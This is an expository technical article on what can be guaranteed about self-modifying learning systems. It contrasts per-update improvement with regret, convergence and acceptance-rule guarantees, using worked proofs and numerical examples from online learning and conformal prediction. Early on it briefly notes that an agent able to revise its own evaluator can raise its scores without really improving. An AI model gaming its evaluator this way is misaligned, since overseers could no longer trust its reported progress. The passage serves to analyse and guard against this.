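# Guarantees for Self-Modifying Learning Systems: Per-Step and Long-Run Claims

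## What can be promised about a system that keeps changing

A learning system is a computer program that improves at some class of tasks with experience. Examples include a spam filter that adjusts to new mail and a language model that trains on its own corrected answers. Because the program changes as it runs, a statement about how well it works has to specify which version or period it covers. Some guarantees concern one change at a time. Others concern a total, an average or a limit over the whole run, and a system can satisfy either kind while failing the other.

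*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, under which a program learns from experience if its performance at a class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. Whether a system has improved therefore depends on the tasks and the measure chosen. Here $s_t$ is the version of the system in use at round $t$, and $J(s)$ is the expected score of version $s$ on a fixed range of tasks. An update is one change to the system, taking $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. It may change the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the learning rule or the code. The trajectory is the whole sequence of versions, updates and results. Many systems install only some of the proposed changes. In these systems, the version in use is the incumbent, the proposed replacement is the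 candidate, and the acceptance rule is the test the candidate must pass to replace the incumbent.

In most machine learning a person writes the learning rule and the rule then stays put. Self-modification means an update that the system itself proposes or carries out on the parts that govern its behaviour or its learning. Pu and colleagues use a coding agent to show how deep this can go. The agent may add an instruction to run tests before it submits a patch, which changes how it works. It may change the rule for choosing which past attempts to train on, which changes how it learns. Or it may replace the procedure that revises those selection rules. In symbols,

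$$w_{t+1}=\mathrm{Learn}(w_t;\,q_t,\ \text{new experience}),\qquad (q_{t+1},\,r_{t+1})=r_t(q_t,\ w_{t+1},\ \text{feedback}),$$

where $w$ is the working policy, $q$ the set of choices that steer learning and $r$ the procedure that revises those choices. $r$ appears on both sides of the second equation: the procedure for making changes is itself open to change.

If a self-modifying agent can also revise its evaluator, its scores may rise because the evaluator changed, not because the agent improved. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a suitable acceptance rule makes every accepted change a real improvement with high probability, but only if the rule stays fixed or the system changes it under equally strict conditions. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out a more general problem: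 most guarantees in learning theory assume data, an evaluator and components that exist independently of the learner, but a self-evolving agent produces these itself. Such guarantees then don't apply to the agent, though their conclusions may still be true.

### Five claims

Let $J^*$ be the best expected score that any available version could reach, and $\Delta_t = J^*-J(s_t)$ the gap at round $t$. Most guarantees for changing systems are variants of these five:

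- Steady improvement: no update lowers expected performance, so $J(s_{t+1})\ge J(s_t)$ for every $t$.
- A bound on every round: $\Delta_t\le F(t)$ for all $t$ at once, for some known function $F$.
- Small regret: the system's total loss stays close to the total loss of a comparator, usually the best fixed choice in hindsight.
- Convergence: $\Delta_t\to 0$ as $t$ grows.
- No harmful acceptance: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the acceptance rule never lets through a candidate that is worse than the incumbent.

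Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, require a bound $F$ to hold on every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound is useful when $F$ shrinks roughly like a power of $1/t$.

For regret, Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, give the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\hat\theta_t)-\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta),$$

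where $\ell_t$ is the loss function in round $t$, $\hat\theta_t$ the system's parameters in that round and $\Theta$ the set of allowed fixed choices. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that average regret falls to zero. The loss functions may change from round to round, even at an opponent's whim, which is why the definition uses a comparator and not an absolute target. Engineers in adaptive control usually ask for something else, namely that all signals stay bounded and that the error goes to zero (a later section takes up stability proofs).

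Because $\Delta_t$ is often random, convergence can mean several things. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four senses: the gap may vanish with probability one, on average over possible runs, in probability, or only after averaging over time. The last allows bad rounds to continue forever, provided they become rare.

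In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model whose weights stay fixed). Their basic theorem bounds the probability of a harmful acceptance in a single update, meaning that the agent adopts a candidate whose true gain is zero or negative. Bounding the probability of any harmful acceptance over the whole trajectory requires an error budget, which a later section covers.

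### Two sequences with the same average

Suppose the best fixed version would score 80 in every round, and two systems score as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 65 |
| Collapsing system | 65 | 75 | 80 | 10 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 65 |

Both systems total 455 points where the comparator totals 560, a regret of 105. If both stay at 80 from then on, they converge and their average regret, $105/T$, goes to zero, so they are equal by those two standards. But the steady system never falls more than 30 points short and never gets worse, whereas the fourth version of the collapsing system is 70 points worse than the third. A hospital that relied on the collapsing system in round 4 would be using that much worse version, even though the average regret goes to zero in the long run.

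A system can also collapse infinitely often and still have sublinear regret. Suppose it scores 10 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the perfect squares, and 80 in every other round. By round $T$ it has collapsed at most $\sqrt T$ times, so its regret is at most $70\sqrt T$. That is sublinear, although the score never converges. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, an algorithm with small regret may perform as badly as possible infinitely often. In their drug treatment example, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment available.

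Conversely, a system can improve at every update and still accumulate large regret. Suppose it scores 50, then 55, 57.5, 58.75 and so on, each gain half the one before. Its score never reaches 60, so it stays more than 20 points below the comparator's 80, and regret grows by more than 20 points a round. After 10,000 rounds it has lost over 200,000 points against the comparator, while the system that collapsed a hundred times has lost 7,000.

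*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) proves that steady improvement with more data and learnability are independent properties, and gives examples of all four combinations. Learnability here means, roughly, that some sample size brings the learner near the best achievable error whatever the data distribution. In one example, a learner that memorises improves steadily on a problem that is not learnable in this sense.

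A strict acceptance rule can also stop progress. If every accepted change must cut the expected error by at least $\tau$, as under the rule of Wang and colleagues, the number of accepted changes cannot exceed the initial excess error divided by $\tau$. For example, if the error starts at 0.30, the best possible error is 0.10 and $\tau=0.02$, the system can accept at most ten changes. It may stop well before the tenth because no candidate cuts the error by at least $\tau$.

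### Which claims imply which

In the table, the loss in each round is the gap $\Delta_t$, so regret is the sum of the gaps. Each inference requires the assumption in the last column.

| From | To | What one has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Latest version at least as good as the first | The measure and the tasks stay the same |
| Steady improvement | Convergence | Each update closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap |
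| A bound on every round | Convergence and sublinear regret | The bound shrinks like a power of $1/t$ |
| Sublinear regret | A shrinking bound on every round | Steady improvement |
| Convergence | Sublinear regret | The system can recover from its mistakes |
| No harmful acceptance | Latest version at least as good as the first | The measure and the tasks stay the same, and nothing changes the system except accepted updates |
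| No harmful acceptance | Convergence | Candidates that close a fixed fraction of the gap keep turning up and keep passing |

A bound on regret also bounds the latest gap if the gaps never grow. The latest gap is then the smallest so far and cannot exceed the average, so $\Delta_T\le \mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. Without steady improvement, the perfect-squares system is a counterexample. Conversely, Liu and colleagues show that if the bound on every round falls like $t^{-\kappa}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, regret grows at most like $T^{1-\kappa}$, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability.

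Recovery matters because an action in a general environment can have permanent consequences. If losses are bounded and actions have no lasting effects, gaps that go to zero have an average that goes to zero, so regret is sublinear. But Leike and colleagues measure the gap from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap, where good performance is permanently out of reach, therefore counts as having converged if it acts optimally within the trap. Regret still compares it with a policy that never fell in. To get sublinear regret from convergence, Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, along with some milder conditions on how the agent discounts future reward.

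For the sixth row, Cai and colleagues prove a stronger version. If the error probabilities of all the tests in a run add up to at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the gains that the tests certified. The tests need not be independent. The weak point is the last row, because a rule can avoid accepting harmful changes by rejecting everything. In their experiment on data-science coding problems, three ways of generating changes produced 288 candidates. Between 26% and 39% of each batch met the improvement target when the researchers measured them again on separate tasks, but the acceptance rule, which used 48 validation tasks, accepted two.

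What can be guaranteed also depends on which version of the system is kept. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) compares three standards for learning in two-player zero-sum games, which require the latest strategy, a randomly chosen past strategy, or the best strategy so far to be near equilibrium. For one widely used algorithm, on a class of games with two actions per player, the best strategy so far approaches equilibrium at a rate of at least $T^{-1/6}$ in every game. No polynomial rate holds across the class for a random past strategy, and no rate at all holds across the class for the latest. A developer who can store old versions and tell which was best therefore needs a weaker theorem than one who has to run the latest.

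### Expected and realised improvement

All of this is about $J$, which is an expectation that nobody observes. What a developer sees is a score on a finite sample, and a positive difference there may be luck. The trouble gets worse when the same sample serves to choose among candidates. If $\hat\Delta(c,b)$ is the observed gain of candidate $c$ over the incumbent $b$, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{c}\hat\Delta(c,b)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{c}\mathbb E\big[\hat\Delta(c,b)\big].$$

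If ten candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, at least one will nearly always look better on validation data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this leads to mistaken updates under a rule that accepts any positive validation gain. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on data kept apart from the start. The share was 38% to 64% for observed gains of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

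A related distinction applies within a single round when the system acts partly at random. In a bandit problem (a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards), the gap from the best option's average reward can be measured for the policy on average or for the option it picked. A policy with a 1% chance of picking a terrible option each round has a small expected gap in every round, but a large realised gap in the rounds when it picks that option.

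The way bad rounds are counted affects whether an algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite bound on the number of seriously bad rounds. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both across all simple two-option bandits. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found that the proof assumes deterministic policies. A randomised policy can keep trying the worse option forever with a shrinking probability. If rounds are counted by the policy's expected gap, the bad rounds eventually stop, and both guarantees are possible together.

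A regret bound can also hold with high probability but fail in expectation. Suppose a system works perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 but stays 70 points below the best level forever in the other. It satisfies an excellent regret bound with probability 0.99, yet its expected regret is $0.7T$, which is linear in $T$.

### Better than the last version, or better than the first

Improvement over the incumbent and improvement over the original system are linked by a plain sum:

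$$J(s_K)-J(s_0)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[J(s_{k+1})-J(s_k)\big].$$

If no update makes the system worse, a series of updates doesn't either. In practice, though, acceptance rules often allow a small loss, and a loss of half a point per update can add up to ten points over twenty updates. In medical software, this slow decline is called *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a series of diagnostic models, each slightly worse than the last on one of two accuracy measures and better on the other by half as much. A rule that compared each candidate only with the most recently approved model accepted these models, and by the end both measures were significantly below those of the initial model. Rules that compared each candidate with every previously approved model limited the decline.

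A first update can also look harmless and leave the system worse off one step later. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Sneha and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on their own corrected answers to mathematics and coding problems in two successive rounds, and scored the models after each round against the unchanged original. In the main comparison, which pooled 32 runs of two models, the best-looking candidate was 0.02 percentage points above the original after the first update and 1.76 points below it after the second. Most of that drop came from Llama-3.2-3B, which went from +0.28 to −3.16, while Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Choosing the best candidate hid some of the damage from the first update, which lowered the score by 0.69 points when averaged over all three candidates in each run. Two other models lost more than three points after the first update and lost more after the second.

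In this experiment, nine Llama-3.2-3B runs showed a gain after the first update, but seven of those nine were below the original model after the second. The second update did not have to pass any test, and follow-up controls could not establish whether the first update caused the later loss or whether the training recipe does harm whenever it is used.

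## Regret bounds and what they leave open about a single update

Regret theory grew out of games that the same players repeat many times. In each round a player picks a strategy, and only then does nature or an opponent reveal the loss. Gibson and Acharya trace the comparison with the best fixed strategy to David Blackwell and James Hannan, who worked on repeated games in the 1950s. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, goes back a little further, to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book on decision theory by Abraham Wald. Savage considered a single decision. Hannan extended the idea to a sequence of games in 1957 and designed a randomised strategy whose expected average regret vanishes. (Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion".)

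The proof below works with regret against any fixed choice $u$ in the allowed set $\Theta$, not only the best one:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u)\big],$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the system's parameters in round $t$. The system doesn't have to know which $u$ will turn out best, because a bound that holds for every $u$ covers that one as well.

### The square-root bound, line by line

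Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, had in mind problems like factory and farm production, where the producer learns what the goods are worth only after making them. His algorithm, online gradient descent, moves the parameters a short way against the gradient $g_t$ of the loss it has just seen. If that takes them outside $\Theta$, it moves them to the nearest point inside:

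$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_\Theta(\theta_t-\eta_t g_t),\qquad \eta_t=\frac{D}{G\sqrt t}.$$

Here $D$ is the diameter of $\Theta$ and $G$ is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. The proof requires $\Theta$ to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and each loss to be convex, meaning that its graph never falls below its tangents. The losses may come from anywhere, including an opponent who has already seen $\theta_t$. Gibson and Acharya's version of the proof is as follows.

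1. By convexity, the excess loss in round $t$ is at most a linear expression: $\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u)\le g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)$.
2. Moving to the nearest point of $\Theta$ cannot increase the distance to $u$, which lies in $\Theta$. Expanding the squared distance after the update gives
$$\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|\theta_t-u\|^2-2\eta_t\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)+\eta_t^2\|g_t\|^2.$$
3. Rearranging, and putting $G$ in place of the gradient's length, gives
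$$2\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)\le\frac{\|\theta_t-u\|^2-\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2}{\eta_t}+\eta_tG^2.$$
4. Now add up all $T$ rounds. The distance $\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2$ appears with a minus sign in round $t$ and with a plus sign in round $t+1$, so most of it cancels. This is the telescoping step. It leaves $\|\theta_t-u\|^2\,(1/\eta_t-1/\eta_{t-1})$ for each round, where $1/\eta_0$ counts as zero. No distance exceeds $D$ and the brackets add up to $1/\eta_T$, so the distance terms together come to at most $D^2/\eta_T$.
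5. Since $\sum_{t=1}^{T}1/\sqrt t\le2\sqrt T$, it follows that
$$2\,\mathrm{Reg}_T(u)\le\frac{D^2}{\eta_T}+G^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\le DG\sqrt T+2DG\sqrt T=3DG\sqrt T.$$

Regret is therefore at most $\tfrac32DG\sqrt T$. The steps must shrink, but not too fast, because very small steps make $D^2/\eta_T$ large, while steps that never shrink make the other term in the last line grow in proportion to $T$.

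Suppose $D=G=1$, so that the system's loss in any round is at most 1 more than the comparator's. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 150, an average of 0.015 per round. The bound allows the system to match the comparator in 9,850 rounds and lose 1 more than it in each of the other 150. There could be even more of these bad rounds, because rounds in which the system beats the comparator offset them.

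A system that knows $T$ in advance can use the constant step $D/(G\sqrt T)$, which improves the bound from 150 to 100. But *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) shows that every algorithm has regret of order $DG\sqrt T$ in the worst case, even if the losses come from a fixed random source. For a one-dimensional example, let a fair coin decide in each round whether the loss is $x$ or $-x$, for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Whatever the system does, its expected loss is zero. After 10,000 tosses, though, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 80 on average, and always choosing the better endpoint would have gained that difference. A system that updates and one that never does therefore have the same expected regret of about 80, so the updates don't cause it.

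The regret bound is much smaller when the losses curve enough. If every loss curves upward at least as fast as $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2$, step sizes of $1/(\alpha t)$ keep the regret below $\tfrac{G^2}{2\alpha}(1+\ln T)$. In a game from Orabona's book, a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 each round, and the loss is the squared error. The bound for this game is $1+\ln T$, or about 10 after 10,000 rounds.

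Researchers are still improving the constants in these bounds. *Gradient-Only Online Convex Optimization with a Single Quadratic Leader* (2026) proves a bound of at most 143 for 10,000 rounds on $[-1,1]$ with $G=1$, compared with 300 for the classic bound, but it is still a bound on total regret. A good worst-case bound is also weak evidence about ordinary use. McMahan and Streeter (2010) point out in *Adaptive Bound Optimization for Online Convex Optimization* that an algorithm can meet such a bound and still incur the worst-case regret on easy problems.

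### Where the single round drops out

The inequality in step 3 alone gives no useful limit on a round's loss. One update moves the parameters by at most $\eta_tG$, so the squared distance to $u$ can fall by as much as about $2D\eta_tG$. Dividing by $2\eta_t$ gives an excess loss of about $DG$, which is already the maximum for any round. The proof works by summing the inequality over rounds, because a round with large excess loss moves the parameters towards $u$, and they can only get so much closer.

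Step 2 does show that the update in any round $t$ brings the parameters closer to $u$ if the excess loss in that round is more than $\eta_tG^2/2$. With $D=G=1$, this threshold is 0.005 in round 10,000. (Stability proofs in adaptive control use the same squared distance as a Lyapunov function.) But being closer to $u$ need not lower the next loss, because $\ell_{t+1}$ may be very different from $\ell_t$. Checking whether the update helped in the next round requires comparing $\ell_{t+1}(\theta_{t+1})$ with the loss without the update, $\ell_{t+1}(\theta_t)$, which does not appear in the proof.

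### A learner whose every update hurts

Let the loss be $x$ in odd rounds and $-x$ in even rounds, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The system starts at 0 and takes steps of $1/\sqrt t$.

| Round | Loss function | Parameter | Loss | Loss without the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | $-x$ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | $x$ | −0.293 | −0.293 | −1 |
| 4 | $-x$ | −0.870 | 0.870 | 0.293 |
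| 5 | $x$ | −0.370 | −0.370 | −0.870 |
| 6 | $-x$ | −0.817 | 0.817 | 0.370 |

Compared with not updating, every update raises the loss on the next round by exactly $1/\sqrt t$ and lowers the most recent loss by the same amount. An acceptance rule that tested each candidate on the most recent loss would therefore accept all of them.

Adding the losses in pairs gives the regret. Rounds 1 and 2 together cost 1, rounds 3 and 4 cost $1/\sqrt3$, rounds 5 and 6 cost $1/\sqrt5$, and so on. After 10,000 rounds the total is

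$$1+\frac1{\sqrt3}+\frac1{\sqrt5}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt{9999}}\approx99.6.$$

Any fixed choice has a total loss of zero because its losses cancel in pairs, so the regret equals the learner's total loss of 99.6, or about 0.01 per round. The bound from step 5, with diameter 2 and these step sizes, is about 299. The learner does well by the regret standard, but a system that never updated would have stayed at 0 and had no regret.

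The system's results also swing widely from round to round, which the small total doesn't show. The parameter settles near $-0.6$, so the system loses about 0.6 in every even round and gains about 0.6 in every odd one. It therefore does worse than $u=0$ in 5,000 rounds.

Still, the damage each update can do is limited and shrinks over time. A step of length at most $\eta_tG$ cannot change any of the losses by more than $\eta_tG^2$, which in this example is 0.01 by round 10,000. This per-step guarantee comes from the size of the steps and would hold even if their directions were random. A system that rewrites its own code has no comparable step size, since changing one line can change everything the program does.

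Small steps also matter a great deal for total regret. The follow-the-leader algorithm switches in each round to whatever point would have been best so far. Orabona runs it on similar alternating losses, with $-0.5x$ in round 1, then $x$ in every even round and $-x$ in every later odd round. From round 2 on, the algorithm jumps between the two ends of the interval and is at the wrong end every time. Its regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 9,998. A sublinear regret bound rules out this kind of failure.

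### What the comparator hides

A system with low regret does nearly as well as its comparator, which may itself be poor. Hazan describes a market with two stocks. One doubles in price, then halves, then doubles again, while the other does the opposite. An investor who holds only one of them gains nothing in the long run. An investor who splits the money evenly and restores the split after every period multiplies it by 1.25 each time, and has about 87 times the starting sum after 20 periods. An algorithm with zero regret against the best single stock could end those 20 periods with only its starting sum.

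A similar weakness appears in the guessing game. Suppose the hidden numbers alternate between 0 and 1. The best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Orabona proves that follow-the-leader's regret in this game is at most $4+4\ln T$, or about 41 here. Its total loss is therefore also roughly 2,500, while someone who noticed the pattern would have almost no loss.

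The obvious remedy is a richer set of comparators, such as all fixed splits of the money or all rules that base the next guess on the last number. Low regret is then a stronger guarantee, but the bound usually grows with the size of the set, through $D$ or the number of alternatives. If a system affects its surroundings, a different policy might have faced different losses, but standard regret evaluates the comparator on the losses the system faced. Policy regret addresses this.

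### Which version the guarantee covers

A developer often trains on a stream of examples and then releases one version. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, a regret bound can be turned into a guarantee for a released version, a step known as online-to-batch conversion. Let $F(\theta)$ be the expected loss of parameters $\theta$ on a fresh example. Since $\theta_t$ depends only on earlier examples, the expected value of $\ell_t(\theta_t)$ equals that of $F(\theta_t)$. Averaging over the run gives

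$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}F(\theta_t)\Big]\le F(u)+\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T(u)]}{T}.$$

This limits the average loss of all $T$ versions, but a developer wants a single version. If $F$ is convex, the loss of the averaged parameters $\bar\theta_T$ is no higher than the average loss of the versions. For gradient descent, Hazan shows that $\mathbb E[F(\bar\theta_T)]\le\min_\theta F(\theta)+3GD/(2\sqrt T)$. The last term is 0.015 when $D=G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the same as before.

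In a neural network $F$ is generally not convex, so averaging the parameters may produce a useless model. Orabona gives two alternatives that don't need convexity. The developer can pick one of the $T$ versions at random, which makes the expected loss exactly the average of the versions' expected losses. Or the developer can train on half of the examples and choose the version that does best on the other half. Both still need an algorithm with low regret, which is hard to get when the losses are not convex.

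Guarantees that hold with high probability are looser. For losses between 0 and 1 and the same regret bound of 150, there is a 95% probability that the average over all versions is within 0.07 of the best possible. For the version chosen on the second half of the examples, Orabona's formula gives a bound of 0.30 that holds with probability 90%.

None of this covers the latest version, which is usually the one in use. Suppose a system runs gradient descent in the background but switches to the worst possible parameters in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9 and so on). With $D=G=1$, the switches add at most 100 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, bringing the total to at most 250, or 0.025 per round. The conversion still applies with that average. A version drawn at random is bad only 1% of the time, but the latest version is certain to be bad because 10,000 is a perfect square.

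A guarantee for the latest version requires a different algorithm or a further argument. Orabona points to a 2019 conversion by Ashok Cutkosky that slightly changes the online algorithm so that the latest version provably converges. This guarantee also describes only how far the latest version is from the best one, so individual updates along the way may still make the system worse. These conversions assume independent examples, and a system that trains on its own output generally breaks that assumption.

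### Bounds for every window

Regret over a whole run can also be low despite a long bad stretch. Let the loss be $x$ for 5,000 rounds and then $-x$ for 5,000 rounds, again on $[-1,1]$ with a start at 0 and steps of $1/\sqrt t$. After the first round, gradient descent stays at $-1$, where its loss is $-1$ per round. When the losses flip, its steps have shrunk to about 0.014, so it needs about 143 rounds to reach $+1$. Over those rounds, its total loss is about 143 higher than that of a system already at $+1$. Its regret for the whole run is still about $-9{,}856$, because every fixed choice has a total loss of zero.

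Interval regret, also called adaptive regret, closes this gap by requiring a bound on every stretch of consecutive rounds, with a new best comparator for each stretch. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof hold in each round, so one can start the sum anywhere. With a constant step $\eta$, the regret over any window of $L$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2L}{2},$$

and the choice $\eta=D/(G\sqrt L)$ makes this $DG\sqrt L$ for every window of that length. Strongly adaptive algorithms achieve the same rate for windows of all lengths at once, up to a factor that is logarithmic in $T$.

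Faster recovery can increase regret on other loss sequences. A developer who tunes the constant step to windows of 100 rounds on $[-1,1]$ sets it to 0.2, and the system then crosses the interval in 10 rounds after the flip instead of 143. On the alternating losses, the same step adds 0.2 to the regret in every second round, so regret after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 instead of 100.

Shorter windows bring the claim closer to single rounds but weaken it. With $D=G=1$, the average excess loss over a window of $L$ rounds is at most $1/\sqrt L$, which is 0.1 for 100 rounds and 0.5 for 4 rounds. For one round the bound is 1, which already follows from $D=G=1$ without any regret analysis. A better analysis won't improve these bounds much, because the coin-toss argument applies to each window separately and rules out a bound on total excess loss better than order $\sqrt L$.

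### Comparators that move

Dynamic regret keeps the whole run but lets the comparator change from round to round:

$$\text{D-Reg}_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u_t)\big].$$

In the example with the flip, a comparator that switches from $-1$ to $+1$ at the right moment gives a dynamic regret of about 144, whereas ordinary regret was large and negative. No system can keep dynamic regret low against every possible comparator sequence, so the bounds depend on how much the comparator moves, usually measured by the path length $P=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$.

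Orabona shows that plain gradient descent with the constant step size $D/(G\sqrt T)$ has dynamic regret of at most $G(D+P)\sqrt T$. The best step size depends on $P$, which nobody knows in advance, so an algorithm called ADER runs copies of gradient descent with different step sizes in parallel (ten of them for 10,000 rounds). It plays a weighted average of their parameters and shifts weight towards the copies that have done well. Its bound grows like $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$ when $D=G=1$, apart from a small extra term. With Orabona's constants, the two bounds for 10,000 rounds are as follows.

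| Path length $P$ | Plain gradient descent | ADER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 365 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 903 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2,342 |
| 1,000 | 100,100 | 6,925 |

The excess loss over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000, so the two largest bounds for plain gradient descent are vacuous. ADER's bound becomes vacuous at a path length of about 2,100, when the comparator crosses the whole set roughly once every five rounds. The path length for the alternating losses is far greater, since the best choice jumps from one end of the interval to the other every round.

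Dynamic regret comes closest to a claim about each round when $u_t$ is the best choice for round $t$. No term in the sum can then be negative, so good rounds can't offset bad ones, and a bound on the total limits how many rounds can be seriously bad. For example, if the best choice moves a total distance of 10, ADER's loss can exceed the best possible loss by 0.5 or more in at most 1,806 of the 10,000 rounds. The bound doesn't show which rounds these are, and they could all be consecutive.

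A dynamic regret bound also does not show whether any particular update helps, even if the environment doesn't change. Suppose the loss is $|x|$ in every round, and the system starts at 0.1 and takes steps of size $1/\sqrt t$. The best choice is always 0, so the path length is zero, and dynamic regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 300. The losses in the first eight rounds are 0.10, 0.90, 0.19, 0.38, 0.12, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.30. Every other update overshoots the minimum and increases the loss.

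## When good averages hide bad steps

Guarantees about coverage rates, safety limits, comparisons with a baseline and mistake counts also often apply to totals or averages over a whole run, so a system can meet them while doing badly at particular steps. Each kind has stronger versions that come closer to applying to individual steps, but these involve tradeoffs.

### Prediction sets that are right nine times in ten

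A forecaster of electricity demand can give a range instead of a single number. This range is a prediction set, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. Conformal prediction builds sets with a chosen coverage, say 90%, around any model's output. It scores each possible value by its distance from the model's prediction and includes every value whose score is at most a threshold $q$. The forecaster can choose $q$ from past scores if the order of the data carries no information, but the resulting sets may not have the chosen coverage when the data drift.

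Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped all assumptions about the data and adjusted the sets after every round instead. In the version that later papers analyse, the update is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ is the step size. A miss widens the next set and a hit narrows it slightly. As in the regret proof, the sum telescopes:

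$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-\alpha)=\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta}.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold $q$ stays close to that range. The set contains everything when $q$ is above 1, so it cannot miss and $q$ falls, and the set is empty when $q$ is below 0, so it must miss and $q$ rises. The right-hand side is therefore at most $(1+\eta)/\eta$ in absolute value for any data. With $\eta=0.05$, the miss rate after 10,000 rounds is within 0.21 percentage points of the target.

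This argument doesn't depend on the quality of any single set. A forecaster that ignores the data, giving the full range nine times and the empty set the tenth, has exactly 90% coverage after every ten rounds. Each full set's coverage is 10 points above the target and each empty set's is 90 points below it, so the average per-round gap is 18 points. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses a scheme of this kind to show that average coverage can be perfect while the average per-round gap stays large.

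Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that the adaptive method also produces sets with 0% coverage infinitely often and sets with 100% coverage infinitely often, assuming a constant step, a fixed model, independent data from one distribution and a rational $\alpha$. With a step of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, three misses in a row raise the threshold to 1.035, and the next set contains everything. The theorem does not give the frequency of these extremes. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an empty set at this step size requires a run of hits so unlikely that no real system would ever produce one.

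Milder swings occur in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a constant step of 0.05 with steps of $t^{-0.6}$ on electricity demand in New South Wales and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Long-run coverage quickly approached 90% with both, so this measure did not distinguish them. On held-out data, the coverage of individual sets kept oscillating with the constant step but stayed close to 90% with the shrinking one. Averages over windows of 1,000 rounds even looked better with the constant step, because it overcorrects for a chance run of misses by giving an overly wide set, which pulls the average back.

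If the steps shrink suitably and the data are independent, the coverage of each individual set converges to the target. However, shrinking the steps loosens the guarantee for arbitrary data. With steps of $t^{-0.6}$, the bound on the long-run error after 10,000 rounds is 5 percentage points instead of 0.21.

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. A forecaster whose every set has exactly 90% coverage misses about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds, give or take 30 by chance. Keeping the number of misses within 5 of 1,000 therefore requires it to deliberately give some sets with the wrong coverage. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that if average coverage must stay within order $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every data sequence, the per-round gaps on independent data add up to at least order $T^{\max(1/2,\beta)}$ in the worst case. Up to $\beta=1/2$, the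 long-run requirement doesn't worsen the rate, since learning the distribution already produces total gaps of order $\sqrt T$. The paper's algorithm achieves the best rate by using ordinary conformal sets and switching to a full or empty set only when another miss or hit would break the long-run limit. The adaptive method with shrinking steps has a worse rate of $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$.

The per-round claim is harder to prove when the data drift. Liang and colleagues allow the distribution to change $N$ times at unknown moments, but still assume independent data. Their algorithm restarts its estimate when recent coverage looks wrong, and the gaps sum to order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

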